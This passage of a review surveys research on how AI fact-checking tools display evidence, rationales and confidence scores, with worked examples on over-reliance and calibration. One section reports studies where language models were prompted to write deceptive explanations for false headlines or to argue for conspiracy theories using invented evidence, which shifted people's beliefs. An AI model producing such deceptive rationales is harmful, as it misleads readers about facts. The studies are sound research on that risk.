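The two are equal when *p* is about 0.74. Below that, people give more correct answers with quotations alone, and above it they do better if they also see the reasoning and the verdict. The same calculation for passages and explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment also happens to give 74%. The exact figure deserves little weight, because people might trust the AI more or less as it improved. Still, Jain and colleagues found that people did better with some of the fuller displays than with quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

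So "show evidence, not conclusions" is poor advice for an accurate AI if all mistakes are equally bad. For fact-checkers, accepting a false answer is usually worse than rejecting a true one, because the false answer may end up in print, while the true one just gets a second check. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 answers. At the rates in Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw passages would catch about 20 more of the false answers than people who read explanations, but would also reject about 130 more of the true ones. An organisation that would rather make six or seven unnecessary checks than publish one error should still choose the passages, though a reader who wants to settle a casual argument probably should not.

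In this example, the people reading explanations would also be right about 95% of the time, the same as if they accepted every answer without reading it, so their checking would add almost nothing. An editor who requires a person to approve each AI verdict to catch mistakes has more reason to withhold the verdict until that person has read the evidence.

### Getting people to open it

Participants in both experiments were paid to use the evidence they were shown, and Irons and colleagues dropped those who repeatedly failed to open it. Ordinary users often skip the evidence. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded how often people hovered over or clicked the references in chatbots' answers. The rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were still highly satisfied, and they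 often agreed with an answer without looking at any of its references, even on systems whose references were less accurate.

An unopened link can also do harm by making an answer seem more credible. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but the participants felt no need to check them. When they did check an answer, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used, so they risked counting the same evidence twice.

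In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, most of whom said they verified chatbots' answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting the sources. In interviews, users called sources crucial but complained about the effort of checking them. In the same project's experiment with 5,151 people, showing sources or the AI's confidence slightly changed how accurate participants thought an answer was, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

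People read much more in a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026). Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 crowdworkers to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of claims. Each person saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics." Each claim came with a true-or-false verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. Four of the eight verdicts were wrong. Below each verdict, participants could open two boxes on the same page to see excerpts from online articles.

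One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and the third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research".

The researchers chose this wording after a pilot study. They had first asked participants whether each claim was true, with no time limit. In the first three sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict or explanation because they didn't need them. The researchers wanted participants to evaluate the AI, so they changed the question. Three people are too few to prove much, but they behaved as advocates of showing evidence without conclusions would hope.

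In the main experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information on the page. Explanations partly took the place of the evidence, as 83% of participants without a real explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

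Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The over-reliance rate, which is how often they used a wrong verdict, was 39.5% with explanations of the verdict, 32.1% with explanations of uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. These differences could be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Choosing "do more research" when the AI was right is a milder failure than giving a wrong answer, since a cautious fact-checker might do the same.

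Explanations had misled people in earlier studies, and Warren and colleagues suggest that having the evidence at hand prevented that in theirs. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because all three groups could open the evidence. A later version of the study, in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that participants agreed with the AI in 50% of the decisions for which they reported using evidence and 64% of the others. Perhaps reading the evidence made them more critical, or perhaps they read more when they already had doubts. Settling the matter would require repeating the experiment with a group that had no evidence to open.

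It is also unclear why so many people opened the boxes. They may have done so because the excerpts were short and sat beside the claim, or because they were being paid and had been told to use nothing from outside the page. Still, copying the layout has little downside. A tool can print the decisive sentence from the council's accounts directly under the claim and keep the link to the full page.

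### The time it takes to read

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw any of the displays were slower than those who worked alone, and the displays with evidence were among the slowest. Irons and colleagues' passages saved time only compared with reading a whole article. Showing evidence therefore saves time for a fact-checker who would otherwise read a 300-page budget, but it slows down a reader who would otherwise have glanced at a headline.

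People short of time may trust an AI less but still rely on it as much. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, a tool for questions about scientific papers. It splits the AI's answer and the papers into separate claims, matches them, and marks claims in the answer that no paper supports and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text twice, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. They liked the idea of a detailed breakdown but found the screen cluttered, and they were working under time pressure.

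These participants were experts and had better evidence than chatbots normally give, so more detail is evidently not enough. A newsroom tool might show one or two quotations per claim and warn only about claims that have none. That would direct a hurried editor to the sentence that most needs attention, but given PaperTrail's results, it would be worth testing whether the editor then changes it.

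### What a quotation leaves out

Evidence shown without a verdict can still favour one. In Jain and colleagues' assistant, the quotations on the screen came from an attempt that had reached the majority verdict, so when that verdict was wrong, raters saw evidence selected in reaching the wrong answer. This did not harm the raters on average, perhaps because they could search for themselves and the pages were mostly about general knowledge. Claims that people spread on purpose are harder to check, because the misleading part is often a true quotation with something missing.

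One of the eight claims in Warren and colleagues' experiment was of this kind. The claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy that went into building it. The words came from a longer passage that a meme attributed to the Canadian academic Thomas Homer-Dixon. A program that compared the quotation with the original would have found no error, but the meme left out the explanation that this applied to badly placed windmills and that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

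The simplest remedy is to show more of the surrounding text. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a system that opens the page and extracts its full text, because search snippets often lack the context needed to check a claim. A tool built this way could show the quoted sentence highlighted within its paragraph. That would probably be enough for the windmill claim, but it would not help if the qualification were 20 pages away.

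Bias can also enter through the search, before the tool picks any quotation. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested what happens when the instructions to Llama 3.1, a language model since surpassed by newer ones, lean towards one answer. About half of the documents it retrieved were unique to one version of the instructions, while its verdicts shifted by no more than 4%. Developers who test only the verdicts could therefore miss a bias that matters when a tool displays evidence and hides the verdict, because its users would see substantially different documents depending on the instructions. The model also refused to write material supporting some potentially harmful claims but readily wrote material against them, which could tilt the search towards refuting them.

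A tool can counter this by running separate searches for and against the claim and showing the best quotation from each. One version of Jain and colleagues' assistant argued both sides, but raters who used it did no better than people working alone. They had to read two complete arguments, twice as much text as in the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the assistant to argue both sides. Two opposing quotations without the arguments would be far shorter, but none of these experiments tried that. The quotations could also give a false impression of balance if one comes from the council's accounts and the other from a leaflet, so the reader needs to know the source of each.

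### Where the evidence comes from

Warren and colleagues hid the names of sources so that participants' opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results, and told participants to assume that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Many were unhappy with this. Some said they "found it difficult to fully trust" evidence without a source, and tried to guess its quality from its format, its language and, above all, whether it contained statistics. Statistics are a bad guide to quality, since the false claim about Port Ellery contains a precise percentage while "the council trimmed its drainage budget slightly" contains none.

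A tool should therefore at least name its sources, but most readers will not recognise every name. *MEDIAREF* (2026) presents a public collection of "media background checks", short summaries of an outlet's ownership, political orientation, editorial practices and record of accuracy. These can inform both the reader and the AI, which may otherwise pass on false material planted for it to find. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* uses a simpler method. It looks up each site in Media Bias/Fact Check, where people rate publishers, and takes its text from the top-ranked credible source.

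However, this kind of rating applies to the publisher, and a reputable newspaper can still repeat a wrong figure. Lists of media outlets are also unlikely to include a town council's accounts, which are the best evidence in the Port Ellery case. A system that accepted only highly rated news sites could exclude the primary sources that professional fact-checkers insist on.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants and found that the credibility of cited sources also depends on which assistant is used. The user's wording had a smaller effect. Some questions began with "Is it true that…?" and others with "From what I have seen, it is likely that…", as a person who already believed the claim might put it. A tool can reduce the effect of wording by rewriting the question in neutral terms before it searches.

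Wikipedia was among the most cited sources for most of the assistants, and fact-checking organisations also appeared often. An existing fact-check may be the most useful search result for a member of the public, but a professional would want to know that it is someone else's verdict and to see the documents behind it. The tool could label each quotation by type, such as official record, news report or earlier fact-check, and group pages that repeat one another. Five articles that took the 40% figure from the same leaflet would then appear as one source, next to the line in the council's accounts that shows a cut of 4%.

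## Showing a verdict and an explanation

A tool that has found the right line in the council's accounts can stop there, or it can add its own verdict and a reason for it. Researchers have tested four main forms, which might look like this for the Port Ellery claim:

- a bare label: "False"
- highlighted words: "False", with "cut" and "40%" shaded red because they did most to push the model's score towards "false"
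- a written rationale: "False. The council's accounts show drainage spending falling from £5.0 million to £4.8 million, a cut of 4%."
- arguments for both sides: a case for "true" that cites a leaflet with the 40% figure, next to a case for "false" that cites the accounts

A reader who sees only a label can judge it only by the tool's general record. Highlighting shows which words influenced the model's verdict, which can expose a silly reason for it, but adds no facts about the council's budget. The rationale contains two figures that the reader can look up. If the tool shows two arguments, she can also compare their sources.

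Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people when it makes the AI's answer easier to check. For example, if an AI names the exit to a maze and draws a path to it, anyone can check the answer by tracing the path. If the path runs through a wall, the exit may still be right, because another route may lead to it. Similarly, a rationale may cite the wrong page of the budget even though the verdict is right. Explanations that highlight words rarely let people confirm an answer in real tasks.

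A rationale can also mislead, because a language model can write an equally fluent one for a wrong verdict. Suppose the tool had answered: "True. The council reduced its drainage budget last year, and residents have reported more flooding since." Both reasons could be accurate, but neither supports the 40% figure. A reader who has not seen the budget can judge little beyond how reasonable the explanation sounds.

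### An explanation or ten passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of whether such rationales are better than the source material. The researchers divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims as true or false with no time limit. The claims came from a collection that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool one another. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons.

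One group saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. Another saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had written from the same paragraphs. Its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | |
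| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | |

Overall, people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, people who saw passages 73%, and people who saw only the claim 59%. The explanations also took less than half as long to read as the passages. But where GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people with no help, which is over-reliance even in the strict sense. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many wrote that the text looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

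People who did catch a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Such contradictions have probably become rarer as models have improved. Some people also relied on the explanations too little. When people answered wrongly despite a correct explanation, they had usually guessed or trusted their own knowledge. One person who had toured Alcatraz accepted a false claim about a music room for well-behaved prisoners because they thought they remembered hearing about it.

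On these figures, people answer correctly more often with explanations than with passages when the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. The previous section's comparison of quotations with full explanations gave a similar threshold, 74%. GPT-3.5's accuracy was only just above it. The estimate is rough, with 16 people in each group, but it shows why the two displays looked equally good on overall accuracy.

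### What a second argument adds

For the last group, Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 argue that each claim was true and, separately, that it was false. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right, because people had to choose between two arguments and sometimes chose the wrong one. Asked to defend a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, GPT-3.5 wrote that he ranked third in career wins. It correctly ranked him fifth in the opposing argument, but some readers believed the false one.

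People most often compared how convincing the two arguments were. In about a quarter of cases, they noticed that both arguments led to the same answer, because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side. People would lose that clue with a model that argues better. By the same kind of calculation as before, two arguments are better than one explanation only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. Showing two arguments therefore makes sense for claims on which a tool's accuracy is close to chance, and would be a nuisance on the rest.

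Two-sided arguments helped people more than one-sided ones in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim for three rounds, and the participant could question both. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one randomly chosen side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

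However, the single adviser was right only about half the time, far less often than a usable fact-checking tool would be. The published breakdown implies that people's accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If people had responded the same way to a better adviser, one that was right about 70% of the time would have matched the debate. The debate's real advantage was that people who started out right were less likely to switch to a wrong answer. Among those with mainstream views, this switch happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser.

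Jain and colleagues' two written arguments did not help, but debate may have helped here because participants could ask about the point that bothered them. Debating a claim also took around 11 minutes.

### Highlighted words, writing style and the speaker's record

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make a model's decisions understandable. In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) compared five kinds of explanation with a label alone. They showed 12 political news items to 180 crowdworkers, split into six groups of 30. Three of the explanations used colours or bars to show how much each word in the item contributed to the verdict. The other two showed social media comments or excerpts from news articles.

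Only one of the five explanations raised people's scores significantly. It was a word display in the style of SHAP, a common method for dividing a model's score among its inputs, and it raised the average from 3.24 to 3.49 on a four-point scale. A second word display used the same SHAP scores but only one colour, so readers could not see whether a word counted for or against the item. People who saw it averaged 3.21, slightly below the group that saw only the label. None of the five explanations changed how willing people were to share the news.

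Two of the word displays also made people's scores more alike, which Lim and Perrault take as a sign that people relied on them. But relying on the displays is useful only if the tool is right. The explanations were mock-ups, and the "agreement with the fact-checker" score compared people's answers with the truth, which measures agreement only if the fact-checker was always right. The experiment therefore can't show whether people over-relied on the tool.

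Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) later replaced the charts with sentences in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*. They had GPT-4o write two kinds of explanation for claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. "Content" explanations covered the claim's wording, such as emotional language or vague pronouns. "Social" explanations covered the speaker's job, party and record of accuracy, and where the speaker had made the claim. Participants did not see an overall verdict, but each explanation gave reasons why the claim was correct or misleading.

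In the first experiment, 213 people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy was 58% without explanations, 73% with content explanations and 71% with social ones. It was 85% when people saw both kinds and the two agreed, but only 61% when they conflicted. People still rated conflicting explanations as more useful than either kind alone, so a developer who asks users which display they find helpful could choose the wrong one.

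A second experiment with 231 people added political claims and showed the explanations one after the other. People got 69% to 78% of their answers right when the explanations agreed and 22% to 35% when they conflicted, compared with 48% and 56% for people who saw no explanation. Gong and colleagues recommend explanations that agree, but designers cannot simply make that happen. Whether the explanations agreed depended on the claim, so people in the two conditions judged different claims, and some of the gap may come from the claims themselves. Hiding one explanation whenever the two disagree would remove a warning without giving users any more evidence.

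Neither kind of explanation helps much with the Port Ellery post. Its neutral, precise wording counts in its favour, and the person who posted it may have an excellent record. Some of Gong and colleagues' participants raised the same problem, complaining that the explanations contained no concrete evidence.

### ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines

In all these experiments, people had to judge whether a claim was true. On social media they may also decide whether to share it, and they sometimes do so without considering whether it is true. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) measured belief and sharing separately. *PNAS* published the paper in December 2024, but the AI fact-checks came from ChatGPT 3.5, and the researchers ran that part of the experiment in March 2023.

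In the experiment, 2,159 people who matched the American population on age, gender, race, education and party saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some people said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The main comparison was between people who saw ChatGPT's fact-check under every headline and people who saw none. The table gives the statistically significant changes, in percentage points.

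| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Correct | 3 | no clear change | +11.1 |
| True | Mistaken ("false") | 4 | −12.8 | no clear change |
| True | Unsure | 13 | no clear change | no clear change |
| False | Correct | 18 | no clear change | no clear change |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |

ChatGPT never labeled a false headline true, but its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones or more selective about what they would share. Its 18 correct warnings about false headlines had no clear effect, while its four mistaken warnings about true headlines did harm. Unsure verdicts seem to have made false headlines more believable. That is worrying, but the result rests on only two headlines, and unsure verdicts had no clear effect on 13 true ones.

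Fact-checks written by people worked much better. They widened the gap between true and false headlines by 18 points for belief and 9 points for sharing, almost entirely because people believed and shared more of the true ones. ChatGPT could hardly have matched that, since it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. It had no web search, and the true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so its training data probably didn't cover many of those events. The human fact-checks also opened with a clear "true" or "false" and commented on the publisher's reputation. The experiment therefore compares clear answers with mostly hesitant ones as much as it compares people with AI.

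Another group could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks. Those who opened one were more likely to share the headline, whatever the verdict, and more likely to believe headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labelled false. The fact-checks may not have caused the belief, because many people may have opened them hoping to confirm what they already thought.

A newer model gave more encouraging results. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans discuss political headlines with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1, which could search the web. Every first reply began with a verdict, and nearly all cited sources. After the conversation, people trusted true headlines more and false ones less, even when the researchers had set up the chatbot to lean towards the opposing political side. Web search and clearer verdicts probably explain most of the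 improvement over ChatGPT 3.5, but people's trust still shifted when the chatbot was wrong or inconclusive.

### Trust in explained and unexplained fact-checks

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, studied trust in the fact-checker. They showed 291 American adults simulated social media posts that either an AI or human fact-checkers had supposedly marked as false. The mark either referred to information that contradicted the post (evidence-based), pointed to suspicious wording (feature-based), or gave no reason.

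People trusted the AI and the human fact-checkers about equally. They saw AI as objective and accurate but also as lacking human judgement, and these two stereotypes cancelled each other out, according to Penn State's account of the study, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*. They preferred some explanation to none and understood evidence-based explanations better than feature-based ones. Yet evidence-based explanations also made them more likely to think about the AI's lack of human judgement, apparently because they see weighing sources, unlike spotting odd phrases, as a job for people rather than machines.

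A developer who wanted only to raise trust might therefore have the tool point out suspicious wording, which is the less useful explanation for checking a claim. The experiment did not measure reliance.

### Explanations written to deceive

GPT-3.5's wrong explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment were unintentional. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately deceptive explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They prompted GPT-3, an even older model, to complete the sentences "This is true because…" and "This is false because…" for news headlines, and kept the best results. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation presented the headline as true and described a nationwide bus tour with a different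 name.

The 589 participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's response and could then change their rating. About half of the responses were deceptive. A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased those effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. The verdict accounted for about 70% of the total harm, so removing the explanation would make a wrong verdict less persuasive but leave most of the harm.

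Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this is because false explanations are more novel or emotional. A simpler reason may be that when the AI agreed with people who already leaned towards the right answer, their ratings had less room to change.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that doing well on a test of careful reasoning did not clearly protect people from deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of it. People were less convinced about false headlines when the reasons given, even if true, did not support the verdict. The bus tour, for example, does not show that anyone announced an "Abort-a-Palooza".

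That version also included trivia questions, and an error in one of them shows how easily people who are checking carefully can accept a plausible but wrong explanation. The researchers listed "The black box in a plane is black" as true, but flight recorders are bright orange, so the explanation they classed as deceptive was correct.

Newer models can still mislead people when a user asks them to, though not all of them do. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told several models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved people's beliefs substantially in both directions. But when GPT-5.2 was told to promote the theory, people's belief in it fell by 14 points. A correction after the conversation undid the effect of arguments for a conspiracy.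 The study tested whole conversations, not short explanations under a verdict, but it suggests developers cannot assume that a better model will refuse to defend a falsehood.

### Why the experiments disagree

Explanations increased over-reliance in some of these experiments but not in others, and much of the difference seems to depend on how hard the explanations were to check. Si and colleagues showed some people both an explanation and passages that ran to nearly 1,900 words per claim. On claims where the explanation was wrong, these people were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the passages alone. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the evidence was only two short excerpts, and explanations of the verdict did not significantly increase over-reliance. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes helped to "spot errors in the AI's logic".

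The text of the explanations also differed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that the explanations in earlier studies were summaries that imitated how a person would reason about a claim. Warren and colleagues' explanations picked out parts of the evidence and linked each one to the verdict, so readers knew what to compare. The thesis cautions that more powerful models may write misleading explanations that are harder to detect. The answer options may also have mattered, since Warren and colleagues' participants could ask for more research if they had doubts, while Si and colleagues' had to answer true or false.

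It is less clear whether human authorship of the rationale matters. People normally write a rationale after finding the evidence, whereas a model can produce one for either answer on request. That is a good reason to expect human rationales to be more reliable, but not to expect readers to treat the same text differently. When Liao and colleagues changed only the supposed source of a fact-check, participants trusted it about equally. The human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment therefore probably did better because of their content. Settling the question would take an experiment in which people and a model write equally accurate and definite rationales.

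The experiments also differed in how often the AI was wrong. It was wrong about half the time in the studies of deception and debate, and apparently never in Lim and Perrault's study. This difference alone can make the same rationale look harmful or helpful. A developer should therefore test a rationale on claims that the tool gets wrong, and report those results separately.

For a tool like the one in the Port Ellery example, the safest rationale is short, with a quotation under each step. An editor who read "True. The council reduced its drainage budget last year" directly above the line from the accounts would see that the sentence was accurate and that the cut was 4%.

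## Showing how confident the system is

An editor with thirty AI verdicts and time to check ten needs to know which are most likely to be wrong. If each verdict comes with only a rationale, she has to read all thirty rationales before she can choose. Many tools therefore add a confidence figure, such as "False, 85%". The figure helps only if the tool is right more often at 85% than at 60%, and if she understands what the 85% refers to.

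### Three sources of a confidence figure

Suppose a language model has to judge the claim that Port Ellery's council cut drainage spending by 40%. A developer can get a confidence figure from it in three ways:

- Ask the same question 20 times, with some randomness in the answers. If 17 of the 20 answers are "false", the confidence is 85%.
- Read the probabilities inside the model. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives "false" 0.90 and "true" 0.06 at the point where the verdict goes, "false" has 94% of the probability shared by the two.
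- Ask the model to state a percentage along with its verdict.

The first method multiplies the cost of every check, and the second requires access that many commercial providers don't give. The third adds little cost and works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, but not how often people who express it are right.

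*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested these methods on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities matched the models' real accuracy best, followed by repeated samples, then phrases such as "probably", then stated percentages. The order can vary by model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that stated confidence can beat token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. A possible reason is that, in Terranova and colleagues' tests, such training made stated confidence more accurate and internal confidence less so. Very small models are a poor choice for stated confidence, because those with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum figures more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right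 (*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, 2026).

All three methods can miss an error in the evidence. If the tool finds only a leaflet with the 40% figure, the model may well answer "true" 20 times out of 20.

### Calibration

A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Researchers usually summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort verdicts into bins by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

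ECE = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is an invented tool that has judged 100 claims:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 12 | 60% | 0 points | 0 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 40 | 80% | 16 points | 8 |

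The ECE is 0 + 3 + 8 = 11 percentage points. The tool is overconfident, and most of the error comes from the verdicts an editor would be least likely to check.

Real systems have done worse. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, found an ECE of 23.5 points for the stated confidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, and 39.4 points for GPT-4o-mini on claims that combine several facts. They then combined two measures into a new confidence score. The first is the gap between the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false". For the second, the model explains why the claim is true and then why it is false, and another model measures how far the two explanations contradict each other. For example, if the claim is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model with reliable information on the subject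 will name Canberra in both explanations, so they will agree. The new score reduced the errors to 12.9 and 20.8 points. Newer models have overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini, but a developer should still measure calibration before showing users a percentage.

Besides a low ECE, a useful score needs discrimination, meaning that right verdicts tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The invented tool was right on 73 claims out of 100. If it displayed "73%" beside every verdict, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help an editor decide which verdicts to check first.

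### Correcting the scores

Developers can recalibrate a tool by comparing its scores with the correct answers on claims they have set aside. The simplest correction for the tool in the table would be to display 80% whenever its score is about 96%.

A common alternative, temperature scaling, corrects all the scores with one number. For a choice between "true" and "false", it divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, the temperature. A confidence of 96% means odds of 24 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces the odds to their square root, about 4.9 to 1, which is a confidence of 83%. It also turns 80% into 67% and 60% into 55%. If every claim had the average confidence of its bin, the ECE would fall from 11 points to about 3.5. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes choosing the temperature on 20% of the data and testing on the rest. With two possible verdicts, temperature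 scaling doesn't change how the claims rank by confidence, so the editor would still check the same ten first.

The correction can fail on claims unlike those used to fit it. One model in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had an ECE of 17.6 points on familiar kinds of questions and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones, using confidence scores averaged over repeated samples. Retraining reduced these to 9.7 and 18.2, which left the model about as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as it had been on familiar ones before retraining. Fact-checkers face this problem constantly, because many of the claims they check are about events that have just happened.

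Terranova and colleagues also found better calibration in English than in the other six languages, whichever method they used. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truth in Contrast* that in languages with little training text, the scores often barely separate true claims from false ones, so even good calibration is of little use. Similarly, a developer who has calibrated a detector on sharp photographs still doesn't know what its scores mean for compressed video or a voice message.

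A newsroom can test a tool on its own material by recording each verdict, the tool's confidence in it and the eventual finding. The test needs plenty of cases, because even if 16 of 20 verdicts in a confidence range turn out to be right, the tool's true accuracy in that range could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

### What "95%" means when fakes are rare

A score can also mislead when fakes are more or less common than they were in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fake pictures and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. The table shows the results for 2,000 pictures.

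| | Half are fake | One in twenty is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake pictures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Real pictures | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Fakes flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Real pictures flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Chance that a flagged picture is fake | 95% | 50% |

The detector works equally well in both cases. In the second, real pictures outnumber fakes by so much that 5% of the real ones is as many pictures as 95% of the fakes. The share of pictures that are fake is called the base rate.

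A developer who tested this detector on equal numbers of real and fake pictures might show "95% likely to be AI-generated" beside every flag. But on a social media feed where one picture in twenty is fake, half of those warnings would be wrong. The absence of a flag would be much more reliable, since in a feed of 2,000 pictures, only five of the 1,810 unflagged ones would be fake.

The right figure therefore depends on where the picture came from. If an editor submits only pictures that already look suspicious, and a third of them are fake, a flagged picture has about a 90% chance of being fake. A tool could ask users roughly how common fakes are in their material and calculate the figure from that. Without this information, it should report the two error rates and give an example: "If one picture in twenty is fake, half of the flagged pictures are real." If the tool shows only "95%", users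 can't tell whether that is the detector's accuracy or the chance that the picture is fake.

### Percentages, categories and words

Interface designers can show the same confidence as "85%", "high confidence" or a phrase such as "sources agree". Warren and colleagues compared such formats in their experiment with 5,151 American AI users, published in October 2026. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with one of the following:

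- no indicator
- a "high" or "low" confidence label
- the same information in a separate chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence

People trusted the chatbot most when they saw a confidence label and least when they saw a percentage, but the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. The format did not reliably affect how accurate people thought the answers were. The level of confidence mattered slightly more. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They evidently did not take the low-confidence warnings as a strong reason for doubt. When people learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell more if the chatbot had shown high confidence.

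The experiment measured attitudes to a single answer but did not test whether people would follow it or look for other sources. It also showed the worded confidence only alongside source icons, so it can't isolate the effect of the words. Reliance matters more than attitudes, and in Jain and colleagues' experiment at Google DeepMind, adding a confidence score to a verdict shown without evidence did not prevent over-reliance.

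People also differ in how much confidence they think a word conveys. Terranova and colleagues asked crowdworkers to give the lowest and highest confidence that each of 80 answers in their own language conveyed. English speakers' ranges were 23 percentage points wide on average. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least confident phrases than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers read less into the most confident phrases. Translating "probably" in an interface may therefore change how much confidence it conveys.

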